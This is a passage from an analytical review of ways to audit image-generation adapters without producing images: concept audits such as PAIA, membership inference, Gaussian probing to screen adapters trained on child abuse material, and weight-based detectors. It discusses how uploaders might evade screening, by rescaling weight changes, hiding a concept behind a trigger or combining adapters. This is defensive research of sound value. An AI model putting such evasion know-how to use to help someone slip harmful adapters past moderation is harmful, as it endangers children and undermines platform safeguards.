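| UnlearnDiff + CLIP | 51% | 98% | 44% | 82% | 1,560 |
| PEZ + classifier | 75% | 76% | 77% | 100% | 1,162 |
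| PEZ + CLIP | 59% | 80% | 55% | 73% | 933 |
| PAIA | 92% | 94% | 92% | 100% | 483, or 54 with stored errors |

These results come from the paper's first version. A second version adds tests against uploaders who adapt to the audit. The first version's text gives 91% accuracy and 94% recall for cartoons, which differs slightly from its table.

Captions almost never produced the celebrities, because a caption describes what is in a photograph, and a description such as "a smiling woman with dark hair" fits many people. With the classifier as judge, the UnlearnDiff searches found 92% of the celebrities that were present, but the published precision implies that they also reported about three-quarters of those that were absent. Yuan and colleagues attribute these false alarms to judges that work well on photographs but badly on generated images. Their celebrity classifier was right 89.2% of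 the time on real pictures. Some of the false alarms could also come from Stable Diffusion 1.5 itself, which can already draw many famous people. A good enough prompt might produce a recognisable likeness that did not come from the adapter.

PAIA was the most accurate method in both categories by a wide margin. Its percentages for celebrities correspond to catching 47 of 50 real cases and wrongly flagging 5 of 50 harmless ones. The false positive rate was 10% for celebrities and about 16% for cartoons. None of the six alternatives had the real trigger, so we can't tell from this comparison how PAIA would do against an auditor who knows it.

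### Changing the prompt and the trigger

The comparison of placeholder prompts described earlier is the most direct test of whether wording matters. None of the three kinds of placeholder did much worse than the original prompts. Yuan and colleagues generated the machine-written captions with a different captioning model from the one used in training, so that the two sets of captions would not match word for word. The random prompts combined five terms from a list of 20.

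The caption result is weaker evidence than it seems, because both captioning models described pictures of the same people and would often have used similar words. The random list isn't quite neutral for celebrities either, since it includes "portrait", "detailed face" and "looking at viewer". The empty prompt is the cleanest test because it contains nothing about the picture. The audit still worked nearly as well with it, which is good evidence that an auditor of Stable Diffusion 1.5 adapters doesn't need to know the prompt's wording.

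The researchers also trained 60 adapters with triggers unrelated to their subjects, to imitate a simple hidden trigger. PAIA reached 94% accuracy on the celebrities, catching every real case, and 92% on the cartoons. Generative evaluation also improved on the celebrities. The version that used captions as prompts and the classifier as judge found 60% of them, up from 6%, although the captions didn't contain the triggers. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models memorise their subjects more strongly when the trigger is unrelated. Many of these adapters produced images of the celebrity without being given the trigger, so the concept was not hidden behind it. The test shows that an unrelated trigger word doesn't stop PAIA from working, but it is much weaker evidence of how PAIA would perform on an adapter trained to behave normally until the trigger appears.

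The choice of outlier detector mattered more than the prompt. On the celebrity models, accuracy fell only to 90% when an angle-based detector replaced the Isolation Forest, and to 89% with one based on nearest neighbours. It fell to 53% with a Gaussian mixture model and 64% with a one-class support vector machine, because both flagged most of the harmless cases. A different cut-off might have improved their accuracy, but the published figures use only one cut-off for each detector. An auditor who adopts the method should therefore check the false positive rate on adapters with known contents before trusting any flag.

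Restoring the cross-attention layers in the early steps improved the results in most of the comparisons, though not all. When the researchers used one time step at a time, the middle ones worked best, which fits a method that gets its signal from the early steps and its indifference to the prompt from the late ones. Putting two or three concepts in an adapter made little difference, apart from a slight drop with two celebrities. About 120 irrelevant images were enough. (The paper gives its usual number as 100 in one place and 200 in another.)

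### Adapters from Civitai

The more realistic test used 690 adapters from Civitai. Yuan and colleagues searched by tag, took the most downloaded results for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and removed duplicates and adapters that only imposed a style. They tested each adapter with ten images of its subject and ten unrelated images. Counted as in the earlier celebrity example, with each set of ten as one test, the published percentages correspond to these figures:

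| Category | Adapters | Real cases caught | Harmless cases flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 174 | 162 | 9 | 5.2% |
| Cartoons | 145 | 140 | 4 | 2.8% |
| Video games | 192 | 187 | 11 | 5.7% |
| Films | 179 | 168 | 15 | 8.4% |
| All | 690 | 657 | 39 | 5.7% |

The audit caught 95% of the real cases. The method did at least as well on strangers' adapters, made with all sorts of settings, as on the researchers' own, which is encouraging. But popular adapters are probably better trained than most, which should make them easier to detect. The neighbour's adapter might have only ten downloads and be poorly trained. The paper also describes the positive images only as images associated with the concept. If some were samples the uploader had generated with the adapter, they would be easier to recognise than independent photographs.

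Many of the mistakes involved closely related concepts, such as characters from the same film (the paper's example is *Star Wars*) or different subjects by the same creator. Films have the highest false positive rate in the table. An adapter trained on one character from a film has probably also learned something about the costumes, lighting and sets, which lowers the error on pictures of the other characters. This confusion may hardly matter to a film studio, which may own both characters, but it matters a great deal if the question is which of two sisters somebody trained an adapter on. In that case, adding photographs of the other sister, or pictures taken in the same places, to the irrelevant images would be a sensible precaution.

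A negative result from the audit can also mislead. PAIA measures what the adapter changed, so if the base model already draws someone well, the adapter may have little to improve, and the combined model could pass even though it can generate that person. Yuan and colleagues leave the case of several adapters loaded together to future work. The audit cannot be used where holding the reference images would be a crime, the objection that led to Gaussian probing.

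### What it costs to check a list of names

The paper's abstract claims a speed-up of 18 to 40 times over existing methods, which applies when an auditor checks many concepts in the same adapter. The errors for the irrelevant images don't depend on the concept, so the auditor can compute them once and reuse them. The first celebrity takes 483 seconds and each further one takes 54, compared with between 933 and 2,010 seconds for the prompt searches. An audit of a single concept is therefore only about two to four times as fast as the prompt searches. It is also slower than writing captions and looking at the results, which takes 75 seconds but barely works for celebrities.

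Each new upload needs a new set of errors for the irrelevant images. At 483 seconds per adapter, checking 100,000 adapters for one concept would take about 13,400 machine-hours on the researchers' hardware, or 19 machines running day and night for a month. A large platform could probably afford that, but checking every upload against a list of 1,000 protected people would take much longer, about 15 hours per adapter. At the false positive rate for Civitai celebrities, it would also produce around 52 false flags per adapter, even for adapters that contain nobody on the list.

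This makes the audit much better suited to investigating complaints than to blanket screening. When a named person has reported a particular adapter, the moderator needs to run one test and already has some reason to expect a positive result.

### Whether one particular picture was in the training data

A photographer might ask the narrower question of whether a model's maker trained it on a particular photograph. Answering this is called membership inference. The concept audit can't do it, because it works with pictures the adapter has never seen. Yuan and colleagues accept that an exact match would also be strong evidence about a concept, but they consider the existing methods impractical for large-scale auditing because they often need extensive querying and a good deal of the training data.

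Missing captions are a problem here too, because training lowers the model's error on a picture paired with its caption, and part of that reduction may disappear when the auditor supplies different words. An auditor testing a single picture also can't average out mistakes over a set of ten.

*Probing Local Conditional Fit for Diffusion Model Membership Inference* (2026) measures how well a model denoises a picture with its caption compared with nearby alternatives. When the original caption is missing, a captioning model called BLIP-2 writes a replacement. The alternatives are then captions of other pictures, rewordings of the replacement or an empty prompt. The auditor can also skip words altogether and add random noise to the encoded caption:

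$$e_j = e_B + hU_j,$$

where $e_B$ is the encoded replacement caption, $U_j$ is a random direction and $h$ sets how far to move. Depending on the dataset, one picture takes 64 or 192 runs of the denoising network, on top of writing the caption.

On fine-tuned models, the random directions worked better than alternative captions, and mixing the two made the results worse. On LAION-MI, a benchmark for testing whether pictures were in a large model's original training data, the empty prompt did best instead, but its AUROC was only 0.564, which is far too weak to support an accusation about an individual photograph. The best comparison in these tests also depended on which caption the auditor had, so an auditor has to choose a placeholder more carefully than seems necessary with PAIA.

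*Noise as a Probe* (2026) runs a picture backwards through a public model to find the starting noise that corresponds to it, then uses that noise to test the fine-tuned model. The method remained effective when the public model was a different version from the one the target's maker had started with. The paper also tests what happens without the original captions. It suggests that attacks which run the whole generation process are more sensitive to a changed caption, probably because the effect of the change accumulates over many successive predictions. Methods such as PAIA avoid this accumulation because they add noise to the real picture and make a separate prediction at each step.

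Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report much higher figures for music generators in *Auditing Training Data in Generative Music Models via Black-Box Membership Inference*. They have a model caption a track, give the caption to the generator under audit, and compare the output with the original track. A classifier trained on other generators, whose training data is partly known, then decides whether the two are similar enough to suggest that the audited generator was trained on the track. The auditor needs neither the original caption nor the generator's weights. The best configuration was 98.6% accurate, with a false positive rate of 1.9%.

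This is hard to read as a solution because the classifier could do well by learning to tell existing recordings from AI-generated ones. The tracks from the training data came from existing music collections, while Liu and colleagues made the comparison tracks with another AI music generator so that both sets would match in genre and instruments. A musician who suspects a company of using a song will normally have a real recording whether or not the company used it, and the 1.9% was not measured on real recordings outside the training data. When the researchers had Gemini rate how similar the original and generated tracks were, the averages were 7.44 out of 10 for tracks in the training data and 6.94 for the others, a much smaller gap than 98.6% accuracy would suggest. They also cite earlier work that did little better than chance on individual tracks from one of the same generators. A test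 on real recordings known to be outside the training data would settle whether the classifier detects training data.

To test a model that takes pictures as input and answers in text, the auditor has to supply an instruction as well as the picture and its accompanying text. *Revealing Training Data Exposure in Vision–Language Large Models via Parameter Gradients* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for such models called GradAudit. It uses gradients, which show how each weight would have to change to reduce the model's error on a given example. The auditor first computes the average gradient over examples known to be in the training data. The auditor then splits the gradients of the last few layers into rows and columns, keeps the pieces that distinguish known training examples from examples known not to be in the training data, and measures how closely the gradient of the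 example being tested points in the same direction as the average.

Zhu and colleagues tested GradAudit on the medical model LLaVA-Med with five instructions, from "Describe the medical image" to "What are the key observations in this medical image?" The AUROC was between 0.6535 and 0.6538 every time, so the wording made almost no difference, but detection was weak. With the cut-off set to flag 5% of examples from outside the training set, the test caught only about 10% of the training examples. GradAudit did better on other models, with an AUROC of up to 0.927 on fashion images used for fine-tuning, but measuring the model's error alone gave 0.909 there.

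The five instructions mean much the same thing, and the picture's own text stayed in place throughout, so this experiment did not test a missing caption. Another GradAudit experiment comes closer. It shuffled pictures and captions from the training data of BLIP-ITM, a model that matches images with text, so that each picture had the wrong caption. GradAudit distinguished the correct pairs from the shuffled ones with an AUROC of 0.855. This helps someone who wants to prove that a picture was used together with its text, but it could mislead someone who has only the picture, because a training picture with the wrong caption may look as though the model never saw it.

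The same difficulty affects Zhu and colleagues' most striking result. They applied GradAudit to 810 captioned frames from Studio Ghibli films and estimated that 55.8% of them had been in the training data of MiniGPT-v2, 88.1% in that of Qwen2-VL and 91.3% in that of LLaVA-Med. The captions came from a dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. If the developers trained on the frames with other text, these pairs of frames and captions were never in the training data, and it is unclear what the percentages measure. The researchers also had no frames known to be outside the training data, so they calibrated the estimates with mismatched pictures and captions.

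## Screening image adapters by their response to random noise

A moderator who suspects that someone made an adapter to produce child abuse images can neither prompt it nor hold the reference pictures that PAIA needs. The moderator has only the adapter file and its base model to work with. Suriyakumar and colleagues at MIT, Boston University and Thorn call judging a model under these limits "evaluation without generation". Their method, Gaussian probing, feeds random noise to the adapted model and records its activations. A classifier then checks whether these activations resemble those from adapters already known to be harmful.

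They require that the auditor be able to compute everything from the two files, without designing prompts, generating images or having anyone review them. The audit must also use little enough computing and storage to run on a large collection of adapters.

The remaining requirement, robustness, is the hardest to meet, because a classifier can separate harmful from harmless adapters by incidental features, such as a higher learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) or quirks of the training images. These features may differ in the next upload, and an uploader can change the training settings without changing the kind of images the adapter produces. The researchers want a signal that comes from the content and persists across datasets and training settings.

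### The procedure

1. Load the adapter into its base model and draw $m$ samples of random noise, called probes. Every adapter gets the same probes.
2. Run $T$ denoising steps from each probe, using a solver that adds no randomness of its own. The researchers used 30 steps.
3. At each step, record the activations at one or more chosen layers. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses a U-Net, a network that shrinks the picture to a coarse grid and then expands it again, and the starting choice there is the block in the middle.
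4. Average the activations over the steps, and then over the probes.
5. Train a linear classifier on the averages from adapters with known contents, and apply it to the new one.

Written as a formula, the record for an adapter with weight changes $\Delta$ is

$$\Phi(\Delta) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H^{(t)}(\Delta;\nu_j), \qquad \nu_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

where $\nu_j$ is a probe and $H^{(t)}(\Delta;\nu_j)$ stands for the activations at step $t$. The record has the same length whatever the adapter's rank. The middle block of Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 1,280 channels, so an auditor who also averages over positions in the picture ends up with 1,280 numbers per adapter.

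Gaussian probing saves human work, since nobody has to write prompts or look at pictures, but it doesn't save computing. With 512 probes and 30 steps, the network runs 15,360 times for each adapter. An ordinary 30-step image takes 60 runs when the software uses an empty prompt alongside the real one, so the same computing would produce 256 images. If a graphics processor did 50 runs a second, one adapter would take about five minutes, and 100,000 adapters a month would occupy about 12 processors full time, which a large platform can afford.

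The claim that the method generates nothing needs qualifying, because each step starts from the latent that the previous step produced. A run of 30 steps therefore takes the noise most of the way to a picture, although the auditor never converts it into pixels. Zewe, in *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, quotes Suriyakumar as saying that the team never runs the model "all the way to the end". An auditor can stop the last step at the recorded layer, so that the software never computes the final latent, but the latent before it may still contain most of a picture in compressed form. A platform would need legal advice on whether that counts as generating an image, and perhaps on whether to stop earlier.

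An obvious improvement would be to adjust the probes until the classifier performs as well as possible, as related methods do. Suriyakumar and colleagues decided against this, also because of legal risk. Adjusted probes might lead the model to generate CSAM, and making the adjustments might count as intent to generate it.

### Why a small weight change shows up

If the adapter's changes are small, their effect on the recorded activations is roughly linear:

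$$H^{(t)}(\Delta;\nu) - H^{(t)}(0;\nu) \approx J_t(\nu)\,\operatorname{vec}(\Delta).$$

Here $\operatorname{vec}(\Delta)$ lists all the weight changes in one column, and the Jacobian $J_t(\nu)$ gives the sensitivity of each activation to each weight in the base model. Averaging both sides over steps and probes gives $\Phi(\Delta) - \Phi(0) \approx \bar{J}\operatorname{vec}(\Delta)$, where $\bar J$ depends only on the base model. Even a large weight change leaves the record almost unchanged if it has little effect on the model's computation.

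On an input $z$, the adapter adds $BAz$ to a single layer's output, so over many probes it adds $BA\bar z$ on average, where $\bar z$ is the average input. Suppose a rank-1 adapter has $A = (1, 2)$ and $B = (0.4, -0.2, 0)$, written as a column, and $\bar z = (0.3, 0.1)$. Then $A\bar z = 0.5$, and the average shift is $(0.2, -0.1, 0)$. Every probe shifts the output along this line by a different amount, so a consistent shift remains after averaging. If $A\bar z$ were zero, the shifts would cancel, and the average shift would be zero even if the adapter greatly changed the layer's response to individual probes.

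Suriyakumar and colleagues argue that low rank gives a reason to expect simple linear classifiers to work, because it confines the shift to a few dimensions. That holds for a single adapter, but the classifier has to compare many adapters, each with its own $B$. It can succeed only if adapters trained on similar content push the activations in similar directions. Low rank doesn't guarantee this, and the researchers treat it as an empirical question.

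The shift also builds up during a run. By the late steps, an adapter trained on pornography has probably pulled the picture towards pornography even without a prompt, and the activations will reflect this. If so, Gaussian probing is a little like generating pictures without a prompt and summarising them without anyone viewing them. It would then work less well on an adapter that stays inactive until it receives a trigger. Suriyakumar and colleagues did not test such adapters.

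### Adapters made for the experiment

The researchers first trained 1,000 adapters on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on legal adult pornography. The ordinary pictures came from seven datasets that included photographs, paintings and fashion. The adult pictures came from three datasets, one of them a collection of anime-style drawings. The team used Thorn's detection software to remove any adult pictures that might be CSAM. They ran the experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.5, on the larger SDXL 1.0, and on FLUX.1-dev, which has 12 billion parameters and uses a transformer instead of a U-Net.

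They chose the training settings at random so that a classifier could not rely on them. Ranks ranged from 4 to 256, and the number of training pictures from 1 to 1,000. For comparison, they trained a second classifier on the weights. There were far too many weights to use uncompressed, so they reduced each layer's weights to 256 numbers with a random projection, in which each number is a randomly weighted sum of the originals.

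When adapters trained on the same datasets appeared in both the training and test sets, the two methods were almost perfect on all three models. This is surprising because the adapters were trained for 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 steps. If the researchers drew these lengths evenly, about a quarter of the adapters had a single training step, which can hardly have taught them to draw anything, yet the methods must have classified most of those correctly too. This is useful for detecting what an adapter was trained on, but it makes a positive result poor evidence that the adapter can produce the material well.

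The recorded layers have to include the part of the model that the adapter changed. Some adapters changed only the text encoder, and probes that recorded only the image network missed them. Adding activations from the text encoder raised recall by 0.282 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and by less on the other two models.

A harder test used adapters trained on one ordinary dataset and one adult dataset, both of which were left out of the methods' training. Auditors need methods that generalise in this way because the next uploader will have different pictures. Both methods still did well. The weight classifier beat Gaussian probing on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1-dev but lost to it on SDXL.

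### Recognising the dataset or its content

Suriyakumar and colleagues attribute the unwelcome result to the weight classifier recognising datasets rather than content. They tested this by pairing the datasets and training classifiers to tell which of the two an adapter came from. If a record reflects only whether the content is adult, a classifier using it should separate an ordinary dataset from an adult one, but do no better than chance on two ordinary datasets or two adult ones. It should separate any pair if the record reflects dataset quirks.

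| Model | Better on unseen datasets | Could probing separate datasets of the same class? |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Weights | Barely better than chance |
| SDXL 1.0 | Probing | To some extent |
| FLUX.1-dev | Weights | Barely better than chance |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1-dev, the compressed weights could separate datasets of the same class, while Gaussian probing mostly could not. This is good evidence that, on those two models, probing relied on the difference between ordinary and adult content. On SDXL, the researchers acknowledge that probing seems to have used both content and dataset identity.

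The test is much weaker evidence about why the weight classifier did well. It shows that the weights contain information about the dataset, but they can also contain information about the content, and the test doesn't show which the original classifier used. Recognising familiar datasets should also help little with unfamiliar ones. On all three models, the method that generalised better could tell datasets apart, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that this ability is a weakness.

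The researchers could still be right if the adult datasets shared some accidental feature, such as framing or compression, which is quite possible with only three datasets. Showing this would take an experiment that changes that feature but not the content.

Probing may still be able to detect finer differences, despite performing at chance within a class. Several of the ordinary datasets are broad mixtures of everyday photographs, so adapters trained on them may differ little. Africa and colleagues reran Gaussian probing on Stable Diffusion 1.5 adapters that each had a single harmless subject, and it sorted them into seven categories with an average AUROC of 0.986. Each category came from its own dataset, so that score may partly reflect differences between datasets rather than subjects.

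### Update size as a shortcut

Suriyakumar and colleagues had better evidence against their weight classifier from SDXL adapters that other people had made, which they collected from Civitai. They labelled each adapter ordinary or adult using its description, users' reports and a classifier applied to its sample images. They give the total as 1,118, but their two groups, of 493 and 525, add up to 1,018. The two methods performed about equally well on these adapters, with an AUROC of 0.924 for probing and 0.920 for the weights.

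The adult adapters differed from the ordinary ones in more than their subject. Their median rank was 64 rather than 32, their median learning rate was 0.0002 rather than 0.0001, and they had slightly more training steps. All of this suggests larger weight changes. The researchers therefore trained a classifier on the size of the change in each layer and nothing else, measured by the Frobenius norm:

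$$\|\Delta W\|_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,k} \Delta W_{ik}^2}.$$

It did about as well as the classifier trained on the compressed weights. The amount that training changed an adapter's weights was apparently enough by itself to distinguish adult from ordinary adapters on Civitai fairly well.

An uploader could exploit this by shrinking the changes in an adult adapter to a typical size. To simulate this, the researchers trained both classifiers on unmodified adapters and tested them on adapters with every layer's change rescaled to a norm of 1. The weight classifier's AUROC fell from 0.920 to 0.832, while Gaussian probing's rose from 0.924 to 0.943. The weight classifier's false positive rate rose by 20%.

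The direction of the result is convincing, but its size is less certain. The published interval, 0.832 ± 0.095, extends above the original 0.920. The rescaling is also a cruder attack than Suriyakumar and colleagues imply. They describe it as preserving what the adapter does, but multiplying $BA$ by a constant changes what the layer adds to its output. A user can correct for a uniform change by loading the adapter at a different strength. Changes that differ between layers are harder to correct, so an uploader would have to check that the rescaled adapter still produced the intended images.

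Under the linear approximation, doubling all the weight changes doubles the shift in the activations, so Gaussian probing does not inherently rule out an effect from the size of the weight changes. The experiment supports the claim that its classifier was not relying on size better than the theory does.

The size of an adapter's changes may also depend on its subject, not only on how it was trained. Africa and colleagues randomised the rank, learning rate and optimiser of their adapters, yet the size of the change in each layer still distinguished the seven harmless subjects with an AUROC of 0.850. Some subjects may need larger changes in particular layers. But this information would be easy to erase, so it is a poor basis for screening uploads from people who want to avoid detection.

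### The test on abuse adapters

The test that motivated the work used 18 CSAM adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for SDXL and 74 for FLUX.1-dev. Authorised bodies held these adapters throughout, and the researchers never possessed them. The researchers have not disclosed how the adapters were found or verified, to avoid helping others locate them. The comparison adapters, both ordinary and adult, came from Civitai.

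A classifier assigned each adapter to one of three classes (ordinary, adult or CSAM). The researchers divided the adapters into five groups and tested the classifier on each group in turn after training it on the other four. They used 512 probes for the two Stable Diffusion models but only 4 for FLUX.1-dev, because of its size and the security restrictions. They combined the activations of several layers because a single layer gave worse results.

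| Model | CSAM adapters | Detected | Ordinary adapters flagged as CSAM | Adult adapters flagged as CSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 18 | Under 1% | About 2–4% |
| SDXL 1.0 | 34 | 34 | Under 1% | About 2–4% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 74 | 4.21% | 1.90% |

The figures in the last row come from the body of the paper. They are consistent with a figure caption that gives a rate of 2–4% for adult adapters, since 1.90% rounds to 2%, and the caption's rate of under 1% for ordinary adapters covers only the other two models. The caption would fit equally well if the body of the paper had swapped the two FLUX.1-dev rates, so it is uncertain which rate belongs to which kind of adapter.

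Detecting all 126 adapters is impressive, particularly since the weight classifier reached AUROCs of only 0.68 to 0.87 when separating CSAM adapters from the others. Even after compression, each adapter's weights come to thousands of numbers, far too many for a classifier trained on only 18 or 34 positive examples. But random projection is a crude way to read weights, and the more selective method of Africa and colleagues roughly matched Gaussian probing on harmless subjects.

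The samples are small. A detector that misses one adapter in ten would still catch 18 out of 18 about 15% of the time.

The variety of the abuse adapters matters as much as their number. If a few people made most of them, the same person's adapters would have appeared in both training and testing, and the classifier could have learned that person's habits. Suriyakumar and colleagues warn about this kind of shortcut elsewhere in the paper. Holding out one maker's adapters at a time would test for it, if the authorised bodies know who made each one.

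Hardware differences could be another shortcut. Activations vary very slightly between types of hardware. The researchers dismiss this because it should affect every class alike, but that is true only if the same machines processed every class. The authorised bodies kept the CSAM adapters, so it would be worth running some ordinary adapters on the machines used for the CSAM ones to check that none get flagged. This would take little effort, though the effect is probably too small to explain the result.

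The false positives are also hard to interpret. The researchers count the ordinary adapters flagged as CSAM as true errors, but suggest that some of the flagged adult adapters may have been trained on abuse images. If so, the detector correctly flagged adapters that had been mislabeled. Platforms in the United States can't lawfully check this by generating images with those adapters.

A false-positive rate of 4.21% would be a heavy burden for a platform. If it received 100,000 ordinary FLUX.1-dev adapters in a month, it would have to resolve about 4,200 false flags using descriptions, sample images and training records. The higher rate for FLUX.1-dev may come from using 4 probes instead of 512, from the different architecture, or from the adapters themselves. Retesting the ordinary adapters with different numbers of probes would be a lawful first step toward finding the cause.

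### Combined adapters, merged models and base models

Gaussian probing addresses only direct training on harmful material. Someone could still train one adapter on holiday photographs of a neighbour and load it together with a popular adult adapter. A screen for adult content would have no reason to flag the first adapter, and the site may allow the second. This gap is serious because the first adapter could also be trained on ordinary photographs of a child.

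Merged models, which blend the weights of several models into one file, are another gap, because an auditor who receives only the blend has no separate adapter to load into a known base. Pretrained models are even harder to screen, because there are far fewer of them and hardly any come with reliable labels. Zewe reports that the team plans to explore whether the method can detect harmful abilities in base models before anyone adapts them.

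The screen will be least reliable when a base model is new, even for ordinary adapters. Each base model needs its own set of labelled abuse adapters, which can exist only after offenders have started making them and an authorised body has obtained some.

Suriyakumar and colleagues raise a different worry about legal content. A platform has to decide which abilities are unacceptable before it can screen for them, and they warn that automated filtering could become censorship without clear policies and human oversight. They also see a milder use for the method in correcting the adult-content labels on hosting sites, which uploaders supply themselves and often get wrong.

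### "100 percent" and deployment

The paper presents the CSAM result as evidence that the classes are separable in the available data, not as a claim of near-perfect detection in practice. The publicity in July 2026 was less careful. Zewe's article for MIT's news office said that the method identified abuse adapters with "100 percent accuracy" but gave no false positive rate. The Croatian news site tportal repeated the figure in *Novi test razotkriva opasne AI modele bez stvaranja ilegalnog sadržaja*.

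The 100% figure is the recall. Accuracy was lower because the classifier got some harmless adapters wrong. A detector that flagged every upload would also have 100% recall, so the figure means little without the false positive rate. The MIT article also says the method determines whether a model can produce CSAM, but the paper's aim was to detect whether someone had trained an adapter on CSAM.

It is unclear whether any platform uses Gaussian probing, and none appears to have announced that it does. According to the paper, which appeared in April 2026, organisations might start deploying it in partnership with Thorn. It includes a request that anyone who finds a way round the method tell the team privately first. Thorn sells platforms detection software called Safer, whose home page, *Proactive Solution for CSE and CSAM Detection*, lists known and new CSAM, grooming and sextortion, but not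 adapter screening.

Platforms were already removing abuse models by other means before the paper appeared. In Thorn's *2025 impact report*, companies that had signed up to its safety principles reported taking down hundreds of models built to create child abuse imagery. According to Suriyakumar and colleagues, Civitai still depends on users and outside organisations to report harmful models, so a screen at upload could catch some of them before anyone downloads them.

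## Reading what a model was trained on from its weights alone

Gaussian probing may run the network thousands of times for each adapter, whereas the detector that Africa and colleagues built at the UK AI Security Institute never runs it. The detector uses an ordinary processor to do some linear algebra on the weight changes in the file, then passes the results to a simple classifier. A moderator could use it on the vaguely titled adapter without loading the adapter into a base model.

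### The direction an update adds

An adapter made for one subject has two jobs in each layer it changes. It has to pick up some cue that the subject is wanted, and it has to add something to the layer's output that makes the subject appear. In the simplest case the weight change does exactly this and nothing else:

$$\Delta W = \gamma\, w a^{\top}, \qquad \Delta W z = \gamma\,(a^{\top} z)\, w.$$

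Here $z$ is the layer's input, $a$ is the cue, $w$ is the direction the update adds, and $\gamma$ is its strength. Take $a = (0.8, 0.6)$, $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $\gamma = 5$:

$$\Delta W = 5\begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.8 & 0.6\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2.4 & 1.8\\ 3.2 & 2.4\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the input equals the cue, the update adds $(3, 4)$, which is five times $w$. If the input is $(0.6, -0.8)$, at right angles to the cue, the update adds nothing. For any other input, the update adds some multiple of $w$.

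An auditor who opens the file sees only the four numbers in the matrix. The singular value decomposition splits them back into cue, direction and strength. It writes any matrix as a sum of such simple pieces, ordered by strength:

$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top} + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{\top} + \dots, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0.$$

The vectors $u_1, u_2, \dots$ all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and so are $v_1, v_2, \dots$ For the matrix above, $\sigma_1 = 5$, $\sigma_2 = 0$, $v_1 = (0.8, 0.6)$ and $u_1 = (0.6, 0.8)$. The leading left singular vector, $u_1$, is therefore the direction the update adds. If the uploader halves every weight, $\sigma_1$ drops to 2.5 and $u_1$ stays where it was. (Its sign is arbitrary, so the software has to align signs before it compares adapters.)

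At rank 1, the direction can be read straight from the matrix $B$ in the file. At higher ranks, the same $\Delta W$ can be split into $B$ and $A$ in infinitely many ways, so two files with identical effects can contain quite different numbers. The decomposition gives the same answer for both because it works on the product $\Delta W$.

Real updates have more than one piece, and $u_1$ is only trustworthy if the first piece is clearly the strongest. Suppose somebody adds to $\Delta W$ a disturbance that lengthens no input by more than a factor $\varepsilon$. The angle $\theta$ through which $u_1$ turns then satisfies

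$$\sin\theta \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma_1 - \sigma_2 - \varepsilon},$$

provided $\varepsilon$ is smaller than the gap $\sigma_1 - \sigma_2$. With $\sigma_1 = 5$, $\sigma_2 = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the direction moves by at most about 6 degrees. If $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are nearly equal, a tiny disturbance can swap them.

Africa and colleagues take $u_1$ from the cross-attention layers. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, they use the changes to 16 $W_V$ matrices, which turn the encoded words of the prompt into the information passed to the picture. Joining the 16 $u_1$ vectors end to end gives a list of 12,480 numbers. The method doesn't need the trigger because $u_1$ is on the picture side of these matrices, while the cue is on the word side. The leading cue vectors $v_1$ identified subjects much less well, with an average AUROC of 0.822 against 0.979 for $u_1$ in the same comparison.

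### Training on harmless stand-ins

A classifier must still be trained on adapters with known contents. Suriyakumar and colleagues arranged for authorised bodies to run their method on real abuse adapters. Africa and colleagues instead trained their own adapters on lawful subjects, and used the apparent age of the people pictured as a proxy for the part of the problem that concerns children.

Their main collection has 957 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, each trained on a single subject: 300 on faces sorted by apparent age, 300 on animal genera, 100 each on birds, scenes and objects, 47 on textures and 10 on land cover. The average AUROC over these seven categories was 0.976, and it fell to 0.50 when the researchers shuffled the labels. They could predict each adapter's rank, learning rate and optimiser from the same vectors no better than by guessing, so the classifier can hardly have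 relied on those settings.

The result on age is the strongest. The classifier sorted adapters into child, youth and adult with an AUROC of 0.993. All the faces came from one collection of AI-generated images, so differences between datasets can't explain the score.

They can explain part of the seven-category result, because each category there came from its own source. Africa and colleagues tested this with birds, which appear in two of their sources. A detector trained to recognise birds from one source recognised those from the other with an AUROC of 0.77 or 0.85, depending on which source it was trained on, compared with 0.957 when it was trained on both. Africa and colleagues conclude that $u_1$ encodes the subject rather than the dataset. The drop suggests that it encodes some of each, although the birds from one source were all woodpeckers of a single genus, which would also make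 the transfer harder.

The paper's further claim that the direction of the update identifies the subject and its magnitude does not is too strong. The eight largest singular values of each layer, which total only 128 numbers per adapter and contain no directions, reached 0.959 on the same task. Direction does have the practical advantage that an uploader cannot change it by rescaling the file.

Stand-ins also avoid a delay that Gaussian probing faces with every new base model, which is waiting for labelled abuse adapters. Anyone can train harmless adapters on the day a base model comes out. Africa and colleagues needed about 80 per category to reach an AUROC of 0.97, though three per category gave 0.87. They had to build a separate detector for each base model, but the approach also worked on SDXL and FLUX.1-schnell, with AUROCs on age of 0.987 and 0.978. The FLUX result matters most in practice,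 because FLUX models account for 69% of the adapters in their survey and Stable Diffusion 1.5 for only 4%.

### Unrelated, mixed and hidden subjects

Most uploads have nothing to do with children, so a usable detector must give low-confidence predictions for them. The researchers ran the age detector on 627 adapters trained on birds, scenes, objects, textures and land cover. The highest of the three age probabilities averaged 0.367 across adapters, barely above the 0.333 expected from guessing, and never exceeded the cut-off of 0.7. With no errors in 627 adapters, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.5%, or about 500 false flags in 100,000 unrelated uploads.

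Africa and colleagues also tried the detector on 100 adapters of people. Again it gave no confident answers, and the average was 0.40. They take this as a sign that the detector responds to age and not merely to faces. But if each adapter depicted people of one age group, a working age detector should have given confident answers for many of them. The lack of confident answers would then suggest that the detector had learned age only as it appears in one collection of AI-generated faces. Testing it on child and adult faces from a second collection would settle this, and would be more informative than more tests on textures and landscapes.

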